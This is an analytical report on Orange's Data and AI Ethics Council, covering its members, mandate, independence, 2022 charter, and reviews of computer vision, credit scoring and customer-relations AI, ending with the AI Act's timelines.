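# Orange's Data and AI Ethics Council

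## The council's members, mandate and procedure

Orange's Data and AI Ethics Council (Conseil d'éthique de la data et de l'IA) is a panel of outside experts that advises the French telecom group Orange on the ethics of its data and artificial intelligence. Orange created it on 23 March 2021. The council gives its advice to the Executive Committee, Orange's top management team, which decides whether to adopt it.

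Orange, formerly France Télécom, had 340 million customers in 26 countries and 123,500 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Yearbook*. An operator of that size has records of whom people call and roughly where their phones are. Orange's mobile payment and lending service, Orange Money, has 47 million active customers. Orange joined a university research chair on personal data in 2014 because its networks were "carrying a growing quantity of personal data", its innovation chief, Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière, said in a statement published by Institut Mines-Télécom.

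Almost everything known about the council comes from Orange's own press releases, web pages and interviews. Outsiders can check who the members are, where they have worked and, to some extent, who supports their research, but they have only Orange's account of what happens in the council's meetings.

### From referral to decision

A case reaches the council by referral (saisine). When Orange (2021) announced the council, it opened this route to outsiders, customer representatives and its own employees. The French term for outsiders, "personnalités externes", is slightly narrower than the English "people outside the company", since it suggests figures of some standing. Neither version lists individual customers, though one with a complaint could presumably come in as an outsider. Orange gave no address for referrals, and it did not say which ones the council must take up or what protects an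 employee who refers a manager's project.

The council studies each case and writes recommendations, which go to the Executive Committee for approval. It can also write forward-looking opinions on how Orange uses data and AI. The announcement did not tie these opinions to any case or make them subject to approval.

The last step, the Executive Committee's response to a recommendation, is the least documented. Orange has published no rule that requires the committee to respond, explain a refusal, or do either by a deadline, so a refusal could leave no public record. In an interview Orange published shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Roxane Adle-Aiguier, the employee who handles project management for the council, listed its main output since 2022. All of it was finished work, such as staff training and recommendations for customer service jobs. Adle-Aiguier mentioned no advice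 the Executive Committee had rejected, which may mean there was none or that Orange does not talk about it.

The interview also shows a change in how the word "validation" is used. In 2021 the Executive Committee validated the council's recommendations. By 2025 Adle-Aiguier was describing the council's own "validation" of a computer vision product (software that extracts information from images) as a guarantee of quality for customers. By Orange's own account of the procedure, this validation is an advisory opinion to the seller's management, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate.

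### A mandate that stops short of the law

In its 2021 announcement, Orange asked the council to write a charter and monitor how the group's entities applied it, in addition to its work on cases and forward-looking opinions. As examples, Orange said the council might check that designers had built non-discrimination and fairness into an AI system from the start, or make sure that Orange did not invade anyone's privacy when it analysed network data to find out why a customer's video service had failed.

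Patrick Donegan, an analyst at the firm HardenStance, thought this too narrow. In an early response in Light Reading, he welcomed the council but argued that ethical design counts for little if an attacker can break into an AI system and reprogram it. He suggested that Orange also join the telecom industry's standards group on securing AI, which BT chaired. The council later wrote a charter that includes a principle on resilience and security.

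The later mandate has a different scope. Orange's web page *Data and AI Ethics Council* describes the mission as defining an ethical framework "excluding regulatory obligations, in line with Orange's values and purpose". The council also advises the Executive Committee on governance and on cases, and monitors how the company applies the principles the committee has approved. The page was online in December 2025, and its wording dates from 2022 or later because it refers to the charter.

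That exclusion is broad, because European data protection law already governs much of what a telecom operator may do with personal data, and the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. Orange's compliance with these laws is a matter for its lawyers and for regulators. The council is left with conduct that the law permits or does not settle. In the case of the faulty video service, the law determines whether Orange may analyse the household's data at all, but the council can still ask whether engineers need data on individual households to find the fault, and whether customers would be surprised to learn of the analysis. A company can answer such questions badly without breaking any rule, so the council can only try to persuade Orange to follow its advice on them.

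It is unclear whether the exclusion covers the council's advice on individual cases, because Orange's wording expressly limits only the framework that the council defines. If the exclusion covers only the framework, members could still tell the Executive Committee that a project looked unlawful. If it also covers advice, they would leave that to the legal department, which would be odd given that three of them are lawyers. However, Adle-Aiguier said that one aim in creating the council was to prepare the group's entities for the AI Act. That aim is consistent with the exclusion if the council's job is to get Orange used to obligations before they become binding. But each new law would then narrow the council's role, unless its members kept asking for more than the law requires.

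Orange's later description of the council omits two parts of the 2021 mandate, the forward-looking opinions and the list of people who may refer a case. Orange now writes only of "concrete use cases that are referred to it", without saying by whom. The 2021 mandate let outsiders refer cases, and Orange has not announced that it withdrew this right.

### The members

Orange chose 11 founding members. Three are lawyers:

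- Claire Levallois-Barth, of the engineering school Télécom Paris, works on data protection.
- Winston Maxwell, also of Télécom Paris, is a former attorney in telecom and data law.
- Caroline Lequesne-Roth, of Université Côte d'Azur, studies surveillance technologies and automated administration.

Three more members come from computing. Raja Chatila is a roboticist at Sorbonne University who has led work on AI ethics for the engineers' association IEEE. Lê Nguyên Hoang researches the security of algorithms and was at the Swiss institute EPFL when he joined the council. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman has worked in machine learning for four decades, in universities and start-ups, and sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

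Mark Hunyadi is a moral philosopher at Louvain who has written a book on trust. Étienne Klein is a physicist and philosopher of science at the French atomic energy commission (CEA). Cécile Dejoux teaches human resources and management at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris. Jean-Noël Lafargue is a programmer, art school lecturer and blogger on digital culture. Sasha Rubel joined as an international expert in responsible AI and open data.

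The council's members are well qualified, and some have audiences of their own. Klein presents a weekly programme on French public radio, and Hoang has a YouTube channel with more than 200,000 subscribers. These audiences matter because the strongest sanction open to an adviser without a vote is to resign and explain why in public.

The council's membership has gaps in its representation of the people Orange's AI affects. None of the biographies mentions a role in a consumer association or trade union. The institutions Orange named for members in 2021 were all in France, Belgium or Switzerland, but by Orange's count nearly 180 million of its customers, more than half the total, are in Africa and the Middle East.

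The membership has hardly changed since. Tracing the few changes requires comparing Orange's successive descriptions of the council, the latest of which is the web page *Ethical AI, our signature* as it stood in February 2026.

| Date | Orange's count | Members named | Chair named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 11 | The 11 founders | Stéphane Richard |
| November 2022 | 11 | None | Michaël Trabbia, "by delegation" |
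| Before the February 2025 summit | 10 | None | None |
| December 2025 | 11 | Ten founders, without Rubel | None |
| February 2026 | 11 | The same ten, with Anne Bouverot | None |

Rubel probably left between November 2022 and the start of 2025, with Bouverot later filling the vacancy. The December 2025 page leaves some doubt, because Orange claimed 11 members there but profiled only ten. It may not have updated the number after Rubel left, or may not have added a profile after Bouverot joined. Orange has not given a date or reason for either change. Ten of the 11 founding members were still on the council after almost five years, so there is no sign of a group resignation. There is also little sign of renewal, although generative AI changed most of what the council had to advise on during that time.

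### Who chairs it

The council's first chair was Stéphane Richard, then Orange's chairman and chief executive. By the time the charter appeared on 15 November 2022, Christel Heydemann was chief executive, and Orange (2022) described the council as "chaired, by delegation, by Michaël Trabbia", Orange's chief technology and innovation officer. Orange did not say who had delegated the task, but it was presumably Heydemann, since the first chair had been the chief executive.

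The council's current chair is not publicly known. Orange named no chair on its council pages of December 2025 and February 2026. Trabbia has since moved to run Orange Wholesale, the division that sells network capacity to other operators, and Bruno Zerbib is now the technology chief. If the role of chair was delegated to the technology chief's post, Zerbib now holds it. If it was delegated to Trabbia personally, he may have kept it or it may have gone back to Heydemann.

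The guess is complicated by Orange's appointment of Usman Javaid in June 2026 as its Chief AI Officer, effective 1 September. *Pour ancrer l'IA dans ses réseaux et la relation client* (Musset, 2026) describes his job as moving AI projects from experiment to large scale, in the networks and in customer relations, and turning the investment into value by 2028. It mentions no role in the ethics council. If Javaid did become chair, the executive responsible for speeding up deployment would preside over the panel meant to question it. Much the same was true of Trabbia, who ran technology and innovation.

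There is a fair argument for having an executive chair the council. Its recommendations have no effect until the Executive Committee adopts them, and a chair who sits on that committee can put them on its agenda and defend them there. An executive can also make project teams hand over documents that they might keep from a professor. The charter is some evidence that this works. Adle-Aiguier says that Heydemann and Trabbia both signed it, and their signatures make it harder for a subsidiary to ignore.

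The drawback is that an executive chair helps to frame the advice and then helps to decide what to do with it. A chair usually also has a large say in which cases the council discusses and for how long, and members may soften a criticism when the person responsible for the product is chairing the meeting. Orange could have kept most of the benefit by appointing an outsider as chair and giving an executive a seat. It has not explained why it chose otherwise.

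### How independent the council is

Orange called the council "consultative and independent" at its launch, and said that it had picked the members for their "independence and neutrality". The members are independent in the sense that their published posts are at universities, research bodies and other outside organisations, and most of them already had a reputation when Orange chose them. But Orange selects the members by a procedure it has not described, and every chair it has named has come from the company. The council does not control its own composition, and there is no public evidence that it controls its agenda.

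Two of the members also have ties to Orange that the company leaves out of their profiles. Orange introduces Bouverot as chair of the board of the École normale supérieure and a former head of Safran Identity & Security and of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. She also spent the first 20 years of her career at Orange, according to the World Economic Forum's biography *Anne Bouverot*. When she moved to the GSMA in 2011, the association listed her last post as executive vice president for mobile services at France Telecom Orange, which she had also represented on the GSMA's board.

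Bouverot left Orange more than 14 years before her name appeared on the council's page, and someone who has run a mobile business may well spot things that a philosopher would miss. But most readers will not picture a former senior executive when Orange writes of "external leaders recognized for their independence". Bouverot also has a weaker link to Orange through Guillaume Poupard. The two appeared in July 2025 as co-chairs of a French advisory body on AI, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, and Poupard became Orange's Chief Trust Officer in February 2026, as reported in TechAfrica News' *Guillaume Poupard Named Orange Chief Trust Officer* (2025). Such shared seats are common in French technology policy and prove little.

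The other tie is research support. Levallois-Barth heads a chair on the values and policies of personal information at Institut Mines-Télécom, the group of schools that includes Télécom Paris. Orange joined the chair in 2014, seven years before it appointed her to the council. When Orange joined, Levallois-Barth said the chair wanted to work with a major digital player. Institut Mines-Télécom's *Partners* gives closing dates for several past sponsors, including BNP Paribas and Dassault Systèmes, but none for Orange.

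Institut Mines-Télécom's brochure for prospective partners, *Chaire Valeurs et politiques des informations personnelles* (2025), describes what companies get in return for their support. Partners help to define the practical cases that the researchers study and have privileged access to the results. They can also expect a stronger brand image on privacy and a tax reduction worth 60% of their support. The institute does not publish how much Orange contributes, and the sum may be modest. But the head of a research programme has a reason to stay on good terms with one of its long-standing backers. Orange mentions the chair in Levallois-Barth's profile but does not mention its own partnership.

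The link is weaker for the members other than her. Hunyadi is affiliated with Institut Mines-Télécom, and his university became a partner of the same chair in 2021, but this doesn't show that Orange funds his work. Maxwell teaches at Télécom Paris, but no public source shows that he holds a chair funded by Orange. Orange has supported a separate chair on the regulation of digital services since 2007, and one of its three leaders is at Télécom Paris, but none of the people named in École polytechnique's *Chaire Innovation & régulation des services numériques* sits on the council. Orange's innovation division funds five research chairs, according to the company's yearbook, which does not name them.

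None of this shows that a member has ever slanted an opinion in Orange's favour. France has a limited number of specialists in telecom data law, and a company that refused anyone with a past connection to it would have a less expert panel. The usual remedy is to declare the interest and let readers judge, which would take one sentence in each member's profile.

Orange has not published minutes of the council's meetings or said whether it pays the members, how long they serve or how often they meet. Confidentiality could explain the missing minutes, since members see products before launch, but not the other omissions. A fee, or an appointment that the company can decline to renew, would affect how freely a member can speak. Orange does publish such details about its board of directors. Its yearbook gives the directors' four-year terms, their attendance rate of 96.4% and the number who count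 as independent. The yearbook also discusses the responsible integration of AI under the board's oversight but does not mention the ethics council.

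## The 2022 charter and how Orange applies it

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Charter, about three pages long in French, is the council's only major work that Orange has published in full. It is also the clearest case of the Executive Committee accepting the council's advice, because the council drew up the charter and the committee approved its principles. However, Orange has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot tell what the committee changed.

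Orange based the charter on European and international recommendations. Its six principles closely match the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, with transparency and accountability merged into one. Orange said when it announced the council that it had contributed to those guidelines. Because the principles are fairly standard, the charter's value depends on the commitments Orange lists under each one.

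### Six principles and 11 commitments

There are 11 commitments in all, and most describe something Orange was already doing.

Under the first principle, contributing to environmental and social wellbeing, Orange lists its goal of carbon neutrality by 2040 and its work to reduce inequality in access to digital technology. *Engage 2025* (Richard, 2020), which set out the company's strategy, already included both. Orange also cites its board seat at the Global Network Initiative, which defends free expression and privacy. It had joined the initiative by 2018, according to Ranking Digital Rights (2018), a group that scores technology and telecom companies on their published policies. None of this is specific to AI, and it gives an engineer choosing between a large model and a small one no guidance on how much energy use is too much. In the yearbook, Orange reports a 49.3% fall in direct and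 energy-related emissions between 2015 and 2025, but that figure is a total for the whole group and doesn't provide this guidance either.

The second principle is to respect human autonomy and keep AI under human supervision. Orange promises to promote technology that preserves people's autonomy, particularly when AI enters the workplace. Its other commitment, which concerns better connectivity, fits the principle poorly. Orange adds that about 34,000 employees design, supervise and maintain its infrastructure, but that number is unrelated to when a person must be able to overrule an AI system.

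On fairness, diversity and non-discrimination, Orange promises to recruit people with varied backgrounds to build its AI, and cites its GEEIS-AI label for gender equality in AI, which it had held since 2020. In April 2020 it also launched an international charter for inclusive AI with the organisation Arborus (ActuIA, 2021). Orange presented the label as a way to raise awareness among everyone involved in producing AI, with human resources as a particular concern. Raising awareness is useful, but it doesn't test whether a model makes more mistakes about some customers than others. Nobody outside Orange has an obvious way to enforce the 2022 charter. A workplace agreement that Orange signed in December 2025 may have more force, at least for staff in France. It includes a section on preventing gender bias in AI, and unions can enforce it if it is a collective agreement in the usual French sense.

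For privacy, Orange refers to an earlier internal policy on personal data. The policy covers every group entity, along with staff, suppliers and subcontractors, whatever the local law, which matters in countries where data protection law is weak. But the charter contains no privacy rule specific to AI, such as a limit on training a model with records collected for billing.

The principle on robustness and security comes closest to an operational duty. Orange commits to protecting the integrity of its algorithms and their data from the design stage. It also checks, "depending on needs and risks", that AI systems keep working in degraded conditions. The first commitment is based on the group's security policy, which the charter links to through what appears to be an internal Orange network address. The file name contains the year 2019.

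This principle partly answers Patrick Donegan's 2021 objection that an attacker could reprogram an ethically designed system. A reprogrammed algorithm has lost its integrity, so Orange at least accepts that security belongs in an ethics charter. But Donegan also wrote in Light Reading that companies protected their AI with proprietary mechanisms of varying quality, or not at all, and he wanted operators to develop common standards. Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom had already joined the standards group he recommended. Orange promises in the charter to take part in standards bodies but names none, and its security policy, which outsiders cannot read, is close to the arrangement he criticised.

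The last principle is to communicate clearly about the purpose of AI systems and to set up a clear chain of responsibility. The only commitment Orange lists here is that it "aims" to be transparent with customers about what its AI is for. It doesn't promise to explain individual decisions, and it doesn't mention employees or other people whose data a system might process. Orange lists no commitment on the chain of responsibility.

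### The governance clause

Most of the new duties come at the end of the charter, where Orange commits to developing five processes. It will turn the values into rules of action that suit each region or culture, and give its subsidiaries the tools and procedures to apply them. It will track how effective its measures are over time and report to the council. It will share its experience inside and outside the company, and take part in public debate and standard-setting.

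The promise to track and report is the most important for the council, which otherwise has little way of knowing whether anyone follows the charter. Read literally, the French text commits Orange to communicating its "actions", not their effectiveness. Orange probably meant both, but giving the council a list of activities would satisfy the literal wording. Orange set no timetable for these reports and did not promise to publish them.

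Local adaptation is reasonable because laws and customs differ widely between the countries where Orange works. The clause's only limit is that the local rules must respect democratic principles. Orange does not state which parts of the charter a subsidiary is not allowed to weaken.

Orange has come to describe the council's role more modestly. In its press release on the charter, Orange said it would apply the text in all subsidiaries "under the supervision" of the council. By early 2025, Adle-Aiguier was describing a body that advises and monitors. The later description is more accurate, because a supervisor can normally order a correction and Orange has never given the council that power.

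### An illustration: finding a video fault

Orange's 2021 example of AI that looks for the cause of a video fault helps show how much the charter settles. The following illustration is not a council opinion, and its technical details are assumptions.

Suppose a customer's set-top box, the router and the equipment on the fibre line regularly send measurements such as signal strength, lost data and restarts. A model compares these with past faults and picks the most likely cause, which might be the router, the line or Orange's video platform. Orange then restarts the equipment remotely, sends a technician, or tells the customer that the problem is in their home.

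| Principle | What it would ask of this system | What the charter leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and wellbeing | Weigh the model's energy use against the technicians' journeys it saves | How to compare the two, and what result would rule the model out |
| Autonomy and supervision | Let an employee overrule the diagnosis | Whether a person must approve a remote restart, a refusal to send a technician, or both |
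| Fairness | Check whether the model is less accurate for some customers, such as those with old equipment | How large a gap in accuracy Orange would accept |
| Privacy | Collect only the data that engineers need to find the fault | Whether this includes the channel a household was watching, and how long Orange may keep the records |
| Robustness and security | Test the model with missing data, as after a storm | The highest acceptable error rate, and how often to repeat the test |
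| Transparency and accountability | Tell customers the purpose of the analysis, and name someone who answers for mistakes | Whether to tell a customer that AI made the diagnosis |

The principles can also conflict. To check whether the model works less well for older customers, Orange would have to link fault records to customers' ages, which means using more personal data. A more accurate diagnosis may also need more detail about how a household uses its connection. The charter contains no order of priority for such cases.

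Some of these gaps are reasonable. No three-page text could set an error rate for every product, and data protection law already restricts what Orange may collect and how long it may keep it. Thresholds fit more naturally in detailed guidelines. Adle-Aiguier said the council had reviewed and validated several such guidelines, but they do not appear to be public. With the charter alone, two teams could make opposite decisions about the same fault-finding system and both claim to have followed it.

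### Ethics officers, training and supplier clauses

Ethics officers have to turn the charter into decisions. In an interview that Orange published in early 2025, Émilie Sirvent-Hien, who directs the company's research programme on responsible AI, said that each country has one or more of these officers and that they apply guidelines and methods from the programme. Orange's *Protecting people in the age of AI* says that the officers also receive the council's studies of particular uses of AI, as do the entities that run the systems studied.

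This gives the council a way to reach people close to the products, which many advisory panels lack. How well it works depends on details Orange has not given, such as how many officers there are, how much time they have for the job and whether they can stop a project. Orange's *Responsible governance at every level* also mentions "Ethics Advisors" in every group entity, who work on the company's general ethics programme. If these are the same people, they have to divide their time between AI and other issues such as corruption and international sanctions.

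Training is the only area with published numbers. According to the yearbook, 60,000 employees, about half the workforce, have received AI training. Orange does not specify how much of it covered ethics and how much covered using the tools. It also counts more than 100,000 users of Dinootoo as part of its internal adoption of AI. If both figures cover the same workforce, at least 40,000 people have used Dinootoo without the training. Orange Business' *Promoting access to responsible digital solutions* reports that 6,600 employees were trained in data protection and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but that training concerns a legal obligation and would exist without the charter.

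Orange reports that 95% of employees had training in compliance fundamentals in 2024, and that 13,000 took a course on detecting corruption between 2022 and 2025. It has published no equivalent percentage for AI ethics. French law requires large companies to run anti-corruption programmes, which may be why Orange counts compliance and anti-corruption training more carefully.

Orange also tries to pass its principles on to suppliers. Adle-Aiguier said that the company includes clauses on both AI ethics and corporate social responsibility (CSR) in its purchasing agreements. Orange publishes a figure only for the CSR clauses, which were in 87% of new supplier contracts in 2025. It updated its Supplier Code of Conduct in March 2023, four months after the charter, and attaches the code to all agreements. In its summary of the code, Orange mentions human rights, working conditions and environmental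 protection, but not AI.

The clauses matter more now than in 2022, because Orange builds some of its products on other companies' models. In 2025 it presented a voice assistant for its TV box that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it signed a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI. A small software supplier will probably accept whatever clause Orange proposes, but a leading AI developer has much less reason to. Orange has not disclosed what OpenAI or Mistral agreed to.

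### Who measures the "100%"?

Sirvent-Hien listed three indicators that Orange uses to follow its progress:

- how many of its products, services and other systems use AI
- how many staff have taken training
- how many uses of AI Orange has studied, or how many projects its divisions and subsidiaries have checked for ethical problems

She gave no values, and apart from the training total, none seems to have been published since. All three totals count activity, so the third includes every reviewed project, whether or not the review changed it. The number of projects Orange altered or dropped after a review would be more informative, but she did not list it.

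On its web page *Ethical AI, our signature*, Orange claims that it develops "100%" of its new AI solutions according to the charter's principles. It doesn't say there who measured this or how. It also doesn't define a new AI solution, so the figure may or may not include systems that it buys or changes to old ones. The council probably didn't measure this, because it examines only the cases that someone submits to it. That leaves the ethics officers or the project teams, who would be assessing their own work.

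The claim could mean that Orange tells all its teams to follow the charter, in which case 100% is a company rule and not a result. It could also mean that every new project goes through an ethics review. Orange could support that reading by publishing how many projects it started and how many it reviewed, and it seems to collect something close to both numbers. If the claim means that every finished system satisfies all six principles, nobody could have measured it, because the charter contains no thresholds. The first reading is the safest until Orange publishes more.

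An outside label might make the claim more credible. Two days after the charter came out, Orange France, BCG GAMMA, L'Oréal and the insurer Malakoff Humanis launched Positive AI (2022), an initiative with a label that aims to make AI ethics concrete for companies. The label carries less weight for Orange because it helped found the initiative, but it would still be better evidence than an unexplained percentage. Orange does not cite the label.

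Ranking Digital Rights provides the nearest thing to an independent check, although it assesses what companies disclose rather than how their products behave. In a scorecard of policies in force on 1 June 2022, more than five months before the charter appeared, Ranking Digital Rights (2022) found that Orange had made no explicit commitment to human rights in developing and using algorithms. The charter did not clearly fill this gap. Orange now describes it as a commitment to respect fundamental rights, but the text mentions human rights only in connection with staff training.

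In June 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (2026) published an index of 12 large telecom companies. Orange came fourth for governance, with 65%, and Ranking Digital Rights found considerable evidence that it did human rights assessments for products, services and government regulations. But Orange had not disclosed whether it did them for its algorithmic systems, an omission Ranking Digital Rights had also found before the council existed. Orange may well do these assessments privately. But it promised in the charter to share its experience outside the company, and publishing the assessment of even one system would be a good way to start.

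## The council's reviews of particular AI uses

Orange has disclosed more about the council's review of computer vision software than about its other reviews. Orange Business, the division that serves companies and public bodies, sells this software, and the council studied seven uses of it to check that it met Orange's ethical principles. Adle-Aiguier described the review in the early 2025 interview with Orange but did not say what the seven uses were, what the council recommended or whether Orange Business changed anything as a result.

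### What the cameras look for

The fullest public description of the product is Orange Business' *Computer Vision Use cases and typical infrastructures studies with Orange* (2023), which gives seven examples. Cameras send video to a computer, often nearby, where a model detects objects, people or events and produces counts or alerts. Orange Business can supply the network and computers, its own recognition software, or a complete system that includes other firms' products.

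| Example | What the software looks for | What Orange Business writes about privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Factory quality control | Faulty products | No problem, because the cameras film no people |
| Factory safety | People in dangerous areas, missing helmets or gloves, falls | Nothing |
| Inspection by drone | The condition of power lines and other installations | Nothing |
| City video | Crowd movements, gatherings, weapons, assaults | Highly sensitive data, subject to the GDPR |
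| Public transport | Passenger numbers, weapons, abandoned luggage, falls | Blur images used for development outside the local network |
| Shops | Visitor numbers, sometimes by sex and age, queues, behaviour in front of products | A high concern, so produce statistics and not data on individuals |
| Forest fires | Smoke and flames | Nothing |

These seven uses match the ones the council studied only in number. Orange Business chose its examples because they were commercially promising and covered a range of technical needs. An ethics panel would have little reason to study a Polish factory where 12 cameras film products. Orange Business mentions neither the council nor the charter in the paper, although the charter had come out five months earlier.

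Uses that film people are the difficult ones. In a tender for a major French city, Orange proposed 150 cameras. In the paper, city cameras would be mainly in the centre and around places such as schools and stadiums, with a link to the security forces' video system. Software can monitor all the screens all day, while a human operator can watch only a few at once. Someone also has to decide when a group of people becomes a "gathering" that warrants an alert, and passers-by have no say in that decision. Once the cameras and servers are in place, adding another type of detection mostly means changing the software.

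Orange Business recommends analysing images from shops on site. This is good for privacy, but it recommends this because of cost, since many shops have slow internet connections. It also writes that the security of images and data "is not seen as a major stake" in shops. This may describe what shopkeepers think, but anyone reviewing the product against the charter's principle on security should still have challenged it.

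Of the examples where people are on camera, only factory safety has no privacy note. A system that detects missing helmets could also show how long each employee spends at each machine, and an employer might be tempted to use that for discipline. Employees can't easily refuse to be on camera at work.

### Unpublished opinions

Orange does not appear to have published any of the council's opinions, including any on computer vision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the council objected to a use or attached conditions to it, whether Orange followed the advice, or how good the advice was.

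In an opinion on facial and behavioural recognition, France's national committee on digital ethics (CNPEN, 2024) declined to rule for or against the technology as a whole. It called for a rigorous assessment of each use, covering whether the technology suits the expected benefit and what its consequences would be over time. Orange's council also worked case by case, which seems the right method. But the national committee publishes its opinions, so anyone can read its reasoning and disagree with it. CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) also includes annexes with the minister's referral and lists of the people the committee heard and the members of its working group. At least one member of Orange's council, Levallois-Barth, knows this practice well, since Orange lists her as a member of the national committee.

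The comparison is a little unfair to Orange, which has trade secrets and unreleased products to protect. But that is a weak excuse for secrecy about computer vision, since Orange Business had already published the number of cameras and the network speeds its customers needed, which reveals more than a one-page summary of the seven cases would.

### Validation as a selling point

Adle-Aiguier told Orange that the council's validation is "a guarantee of quality". The idea is sensible because, if validation helps sell a product, its managers have a reason to bring it to the council and follow the advice, even though the council cannot make them.

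The council's validation is only an advisory opinion, and it may cover less than a buyer expects. Orange Business adapts its software to each customer where necessary. A shop might start by counting visitors and later ask to sort them by age, or a city might connect more cameras. The council's study of the original use wouldn't establish whether the new use was acceptable.

Using the validation as a selling point also puts the council in an awkward position, because a negative opinion could now cost Orange revenue. The members have other jobs and may not care. Still, Orange is relying on their reputations to support a sales argument that customers can't check from public information. Orange Business could solve much of this by giving every buyer a list of the uses the council validated and any conditions it set. It may already do so privately.

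### The four studies of 2023

In 2023 the council studied generative AI and the use of AI in telecom networks, credit scoring and customer relations. It may have done other studies, since Orange introduces this list with "notably". Orange says the council produced recommendations for customer relations staff, but it has disclosed only the subjects of the other three studies.

Telecom operators use AI to direct network traffic, predict breakdowns and find faults. By 2025 Orange had a digital model of its local fibre network, kept up to date with drones and field surveys. It credited the model with preventing 180,000 unnecessary technician visits in France. Another system analyses changes in the optical signal in fibre cables to detect underground water leaks.

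Most of these uses concern equipment, but some affect people. A model that ranks repairs by the number of customers affected could keep putting small villages last. A cable sensitive enough to detect a leak might also pick up traffic or footsteps, and Orange plans to offer leak detection to local authorities.

The French telecom regulator, Arcep (2025), reported that operators were introducing AI gradually and that their operational teams proposed uses for it. A general study suits this approach because the council could not review every small project. However, an engineer then has to notice an ethical problem before anyone can refer it to the council.

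**Credit scoring.** A lender usually looks at income and past loans to predict whether someone will repay. Many people who use mobile money have no bank account, so the lender has to rely on other evidence, such as how often money enters and leaves their phone wallet.

Orange already had an interest in such methods. In 2022 IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, announced a partnership on digital lending with Orange Bank Africa. More than 80% of people in Côte d'Ivoire had mobile money accounts by then, but having these accounts had not yet led them to use formal credit. IFC saw a need for "alternative credit scoring techniques" to serve very small businesses.

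These techniques can bring credit to people whom banks ignore. They can also lead lenders to refuse people who would have repaid and to lend to people who can't afford it. A woman who shares her husband's phone may look like a poor risk because her own account shows little activity. Customers may also not realise that their everyday payments count towards a score.

CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator, lets lenders depart from its draft guidance on assessing borrowers but expects them to justify and document what they do instead. A similar rule would suit the council's advice, which isn't binding either.

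**Customer relations.** Orange uses AI to route calls, answer questions, assist its advisers and analyse contact-centre activity. In Romania, generative AI raised the share of customer requests that a chatbot understood from 75% to 85%, according to Orange's yearbook. The chatbot still misunderstands about one request in seven. People with a strong accent or an unusual problem probably need a human adviser more than most, and may find it harder to reach one.

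Software that helps advisers can also score them. A union delegate objected to this in March 2026, in Seurin's *Plainte relative à la mise en place d'un dispositif de contrôle* (2026). Adle-Aiguier did not say whether the council's recommendations covered monitoring.

**Generative AI.** These systems produce text, images or code on request. They can produce false statements that sound certain, and employees may paste customers' personal data into them. The council studied them in the year before Orange launched Dinootoo, its internal generative AI tool, in January 2024. More than 56,000 employees had used the tool by the time The European Files featured Orange's experience. The council's advice would have been timely, but Orange has not said whether it affected the tool.

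In the month of the launch, Adle-Aiguier, Sirvent-Hien and a colleague gave a talk at SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. SCAI's *Generative and ethical AI seminar* lists its title as "Generative AI: a transformation in progress, Responsible AI governance to be strengthened", which suggests that Orange's own specialists thought responsible AI governance still needed work.

Orange Business has rules for every project, product or service that uses generative AI. It ties them to EU law, the charter and the EU AI Pact, under which companies make voluntary pledges ahead of the AI Act. On the same page, Orange Business tells customers that 11 outsiders take part in the council, but it doesn't claim that the council approved the rules. The rules may be among the group guidelines that the council validated, but the only documented link between the rules and the council is through the charter.

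The ethics officers and business units that receive these studies are the right audience, since a study of credit scoring is most useful to the people who run a lending service. Sharing the studies so widely also weakens the case for keeping them secret. If Orange can send a text to staff in every country where it operates, it could probably publish at least a general part of it.

### Face comparison and mobile loans

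Orange has since promoted two products that raise some of the same issues. No available source shows that the council examined either of them.

The first is Live Recognition, which Orange presents in its yearbook as an anti-fraud tool for sectors such as banking and healthcare. It compares two photos and produces a similarity score within a second, on a PC with no internet connection. A bank could use it to compare a customer's face with the photo on an identity card. Such software typically converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how close the two sets are. The bank has to choose the minimum score it accepts as a match. Raising that threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers.

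A local identity check is less intrusive than searching for a face in a crowd. Edition Multimédi@'s *Pour la reconnaissance faciale à distance ou locale, les enjeux éthiques* (2020) draws the same distinction, but adds that local checks also raise ethical questions. These include whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than others, and what happens to a patient or customer who refuses the check. Keeping the images on a local PC reduces the risk of a leak but does not help with either question.

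The council's computer vision review could have covered face comparison, a form of image recognition, but Orange Business did not include it among its 2023 examples. The council would be well placed to study it because Lequesne-Roth has written about the law of facial recognition and Bouverot used to run Safran Identity & Security, a biometrics company.

Orange announced the second product, a loan service with the financial technology company JUMO, in July 2025. It was to start in Burkina Faso, followed by Mali and Botswana. Customers need no bank account or collateral. They request an amount through Orange Money, and JUMO's AI uses transaction data to determine whether they are eligible. If they are, the money arrives immediately, and the service later collects the repayment automatically.

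JUMO reports that it has lent more than $8 billion to over 31 million people in more than 250 million loans, which averages about $32 a loan and eight loans a person. Such loans can be valuable to a trader who needs stock for the day. But with an average of eight loans each, many people probably borrow repeatedly, and a reviewer would want to know how many take out a new loan because repaying the last one left them short.

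Orange expects JUMO's technology to help bring the cost of risk below 4%. This figure measures lenders' losses, so it is a poor measure of how borrowers fare. Automatic repayment can keep it low even if some customers go without essentials as a result. Orange gave no interest rate or fees in the announcement and did not explain how a customer could challenge a refusal. It is also unclear how much data goes into the score. Orange mentions only transactions, but EDFI's *Proparco makes first investment in a fintech to develop mobile loans*, about an earlier investment in JUMO, refers more broadly to customers' "digital footprints".

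The council's 2023 study of credit scoring may have reached Orange Money's managers before they chose JUMO. In the yearbook, Orange describes the loans as "tailored and responsible" but doesn't mention the study, though it would have been natural to do so if the study had influenced the contract.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classes credit assessment as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. The delay also covers high-risk biometric systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most of the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows. They include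 a ban, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition to identify people in public places.

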